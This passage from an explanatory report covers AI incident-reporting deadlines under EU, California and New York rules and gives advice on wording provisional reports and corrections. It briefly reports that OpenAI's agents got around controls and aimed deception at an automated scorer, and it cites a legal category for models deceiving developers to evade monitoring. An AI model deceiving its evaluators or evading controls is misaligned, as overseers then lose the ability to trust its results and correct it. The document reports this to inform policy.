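Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start of the duties for many stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas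 Banka, Latvia's central bank. Article 73's deadlines will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can meet them by following a voluntary code. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers began. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the reporting schedule. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code also covers disruption that a company reasonably suspects its model of causing, so a signatory can't wait for proof before reporting it.

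In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, but the amended text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

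| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | A final report with the definitive cause, under the draft template | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident that a model caused or may have caused | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary, though the underlying duty is enforceable |
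| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer may amend its report | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The developer may amend its report | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Both state laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

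According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California's law requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. If that is right, a developer in California could delay its report by taking longer to investigate. New York's reasonable-belief test makes this harder, but it could also discourage a developer from looking closely at a worrying alert, because the reporting deadline starts running once the developer has learned enough to form that belief.

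These rules might not have required OpenAI to report its warnings in May and June. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, subject to the limits described earlier. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but most of their deception seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer, so it is arguable whether the fourth kind applies.

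The Next Web makes a similar point about Europe. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so a regulator might still have had a case. But a developer that waits for a legal deadline before acting will often act too late. A 9 percent chance probably does not amount to a reasonable belief, but it is enough to justify a pause that disrupts little.

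### Why several reports are better than one

A company that expects to publish only one report has reason to wait until it is sure. This is roughly why OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. The Bryce committee also published only once, so it had no later report in which to correct the story from Haecht.

Reporting in stages removes much of that pressure. In the first report, the company can describe what it has observed and tell the people affected what they should do immediately. It can confirm or withdraw its claims in later reports and explain the cause in the last one. If each report gives the date of the next, readers know that the company has not finished, and the company is less tempted to fill gaps with guesses.

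OpenAI did this better with Hugging Face. After its first announcement, it gave updates on its blog and at a security conference, then published the technical report in August.

Companies' lawyers may still worry that an early report will be wrong or look like a confession. The laws offer some reassurance. California and New York both ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though whether this will hold in practice is less certain.

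The lawyers have a point, however. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems succeeded at both helping people learn from incidents and punishing those responsible, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reporting. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties like these may lead developers to report on time but disclose as little as possible. Confidentiality may help, although other companies can't learn much from reports they can't see. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers a portal where both developers and members of the public can report in confidence.

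### How to word a provisional report

A provisional report should give every important claim one of three labels. A claim is *known* if someone has checked it against a record that the report identifies. It is *estimated* if the company has inferred it, and the report should then give a range or probability and the reason for it. Anything else that matters is *unknown*, and the report should explain what the company is doing to find out. One existing system for classifying AI incidents similarly marks each technical label as either "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues.

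Suppose a developer publishes this statement about the law firm whose 4,000 files left its network at 2 a.m.:

> A coding agent went rogue on Tuesday and stole 4,000 confidential client files from a law firm. The developer has fixed the problem, and no other customers were affected.

The developer could not have established most of this by Tuesday afternoon. A better version would look like this:

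**First report, Tuesday, 4 p.m. Next update: Thursday at noon.**

| Status | Claim | Basis or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Known | About 4,000 files left the firm's network at 2 a.m. under the agent's account | The firm's network log |
| Known | The developer paused the agent at this firm at 11 a.m. and suspended the deletion of its records | The developer's system logs |
| Estimated | The agent sent the files (70 to 90 percent likely) | Its transcript contains a copy command at 1:58 a.m., but engineers have not matched it to the transfer |
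| Estimated | Between 200 and 700 of the files contain clients' names | The firm opened 100 files at random and found names in 10 |
| Unknown | Whether anyone at the firm requested the transfer | The firm will interview its staff on Wednesday |
| Unknown | Where the files went | The firm is tracing the destination address |
| Unknown | Whether the same thing happened to other customers | Engineers have searched the logs of 12 of 40 similar customers and found no matching transfer |

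The new version leaves out "went rogue" and "stole", because nobody yet knows whether the agent sent the files or whether someone at the firm had asked for them. It also replaces the claim that no other customers were affected with the number of customers whose logs engineers have searched. It is longer and less dramatic, but the firm can use it to decide whether to warn its clients.

Separating confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones also prevents what happened in the Bryce report, where the confirmed claims made the unconfirmed ones look stronger. The committee could have marked the shootings in Aarschot as known, the number of dead as an estimate that was probably too low, and the story of the nailed child as unconfirmed.

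People who repeat a report may drop its labels, as many headlines about PromptLock dropped ESET's caveats. A writer can make this harder by putting the doubt in the main clause. "Engineers do not know whether the agent sent the files" is more difficult to turn into an accusation than "The agent sent the files, according to preliminary findings."

### Corrections that reach the same readers

Suppose engineers discover on Thursday that the copy command at 1:58 a.m. only moved files between two folders inside the firm. A contractor had set up a backup program to use the agent's account, and that program sent the 4,000 files. The developer should publish a correction with a headline such as "Coding agent did not send law firm's files". Most readers would learn nothing from a headline such as "Update on Tuesday's incident".

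The correction should appear wherever the first report did and go to everyone who received that report, including regulators and any journalists who asked about it. The developer should leave the original online with the mistaken claim marked, so that readers can see what changed. Corrections that make the developer look worse should be as prominent as those that make it look better. Readers will eventually notice if a developer publicizes the withdrawal of accusations against its model but raises the number of victims without announcing it.

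The first report would not have been misleading, even though its main estimate was wrong. Claims that the developer calls 80 percent likely should be wrong about one time in five. After a few dozen incidents, the developer can count how many of these claims held up. If only half did, its investigators are overconfident, and it should correct for that when deciding whether later reports meet the threshold for a pause or a withdrawal.
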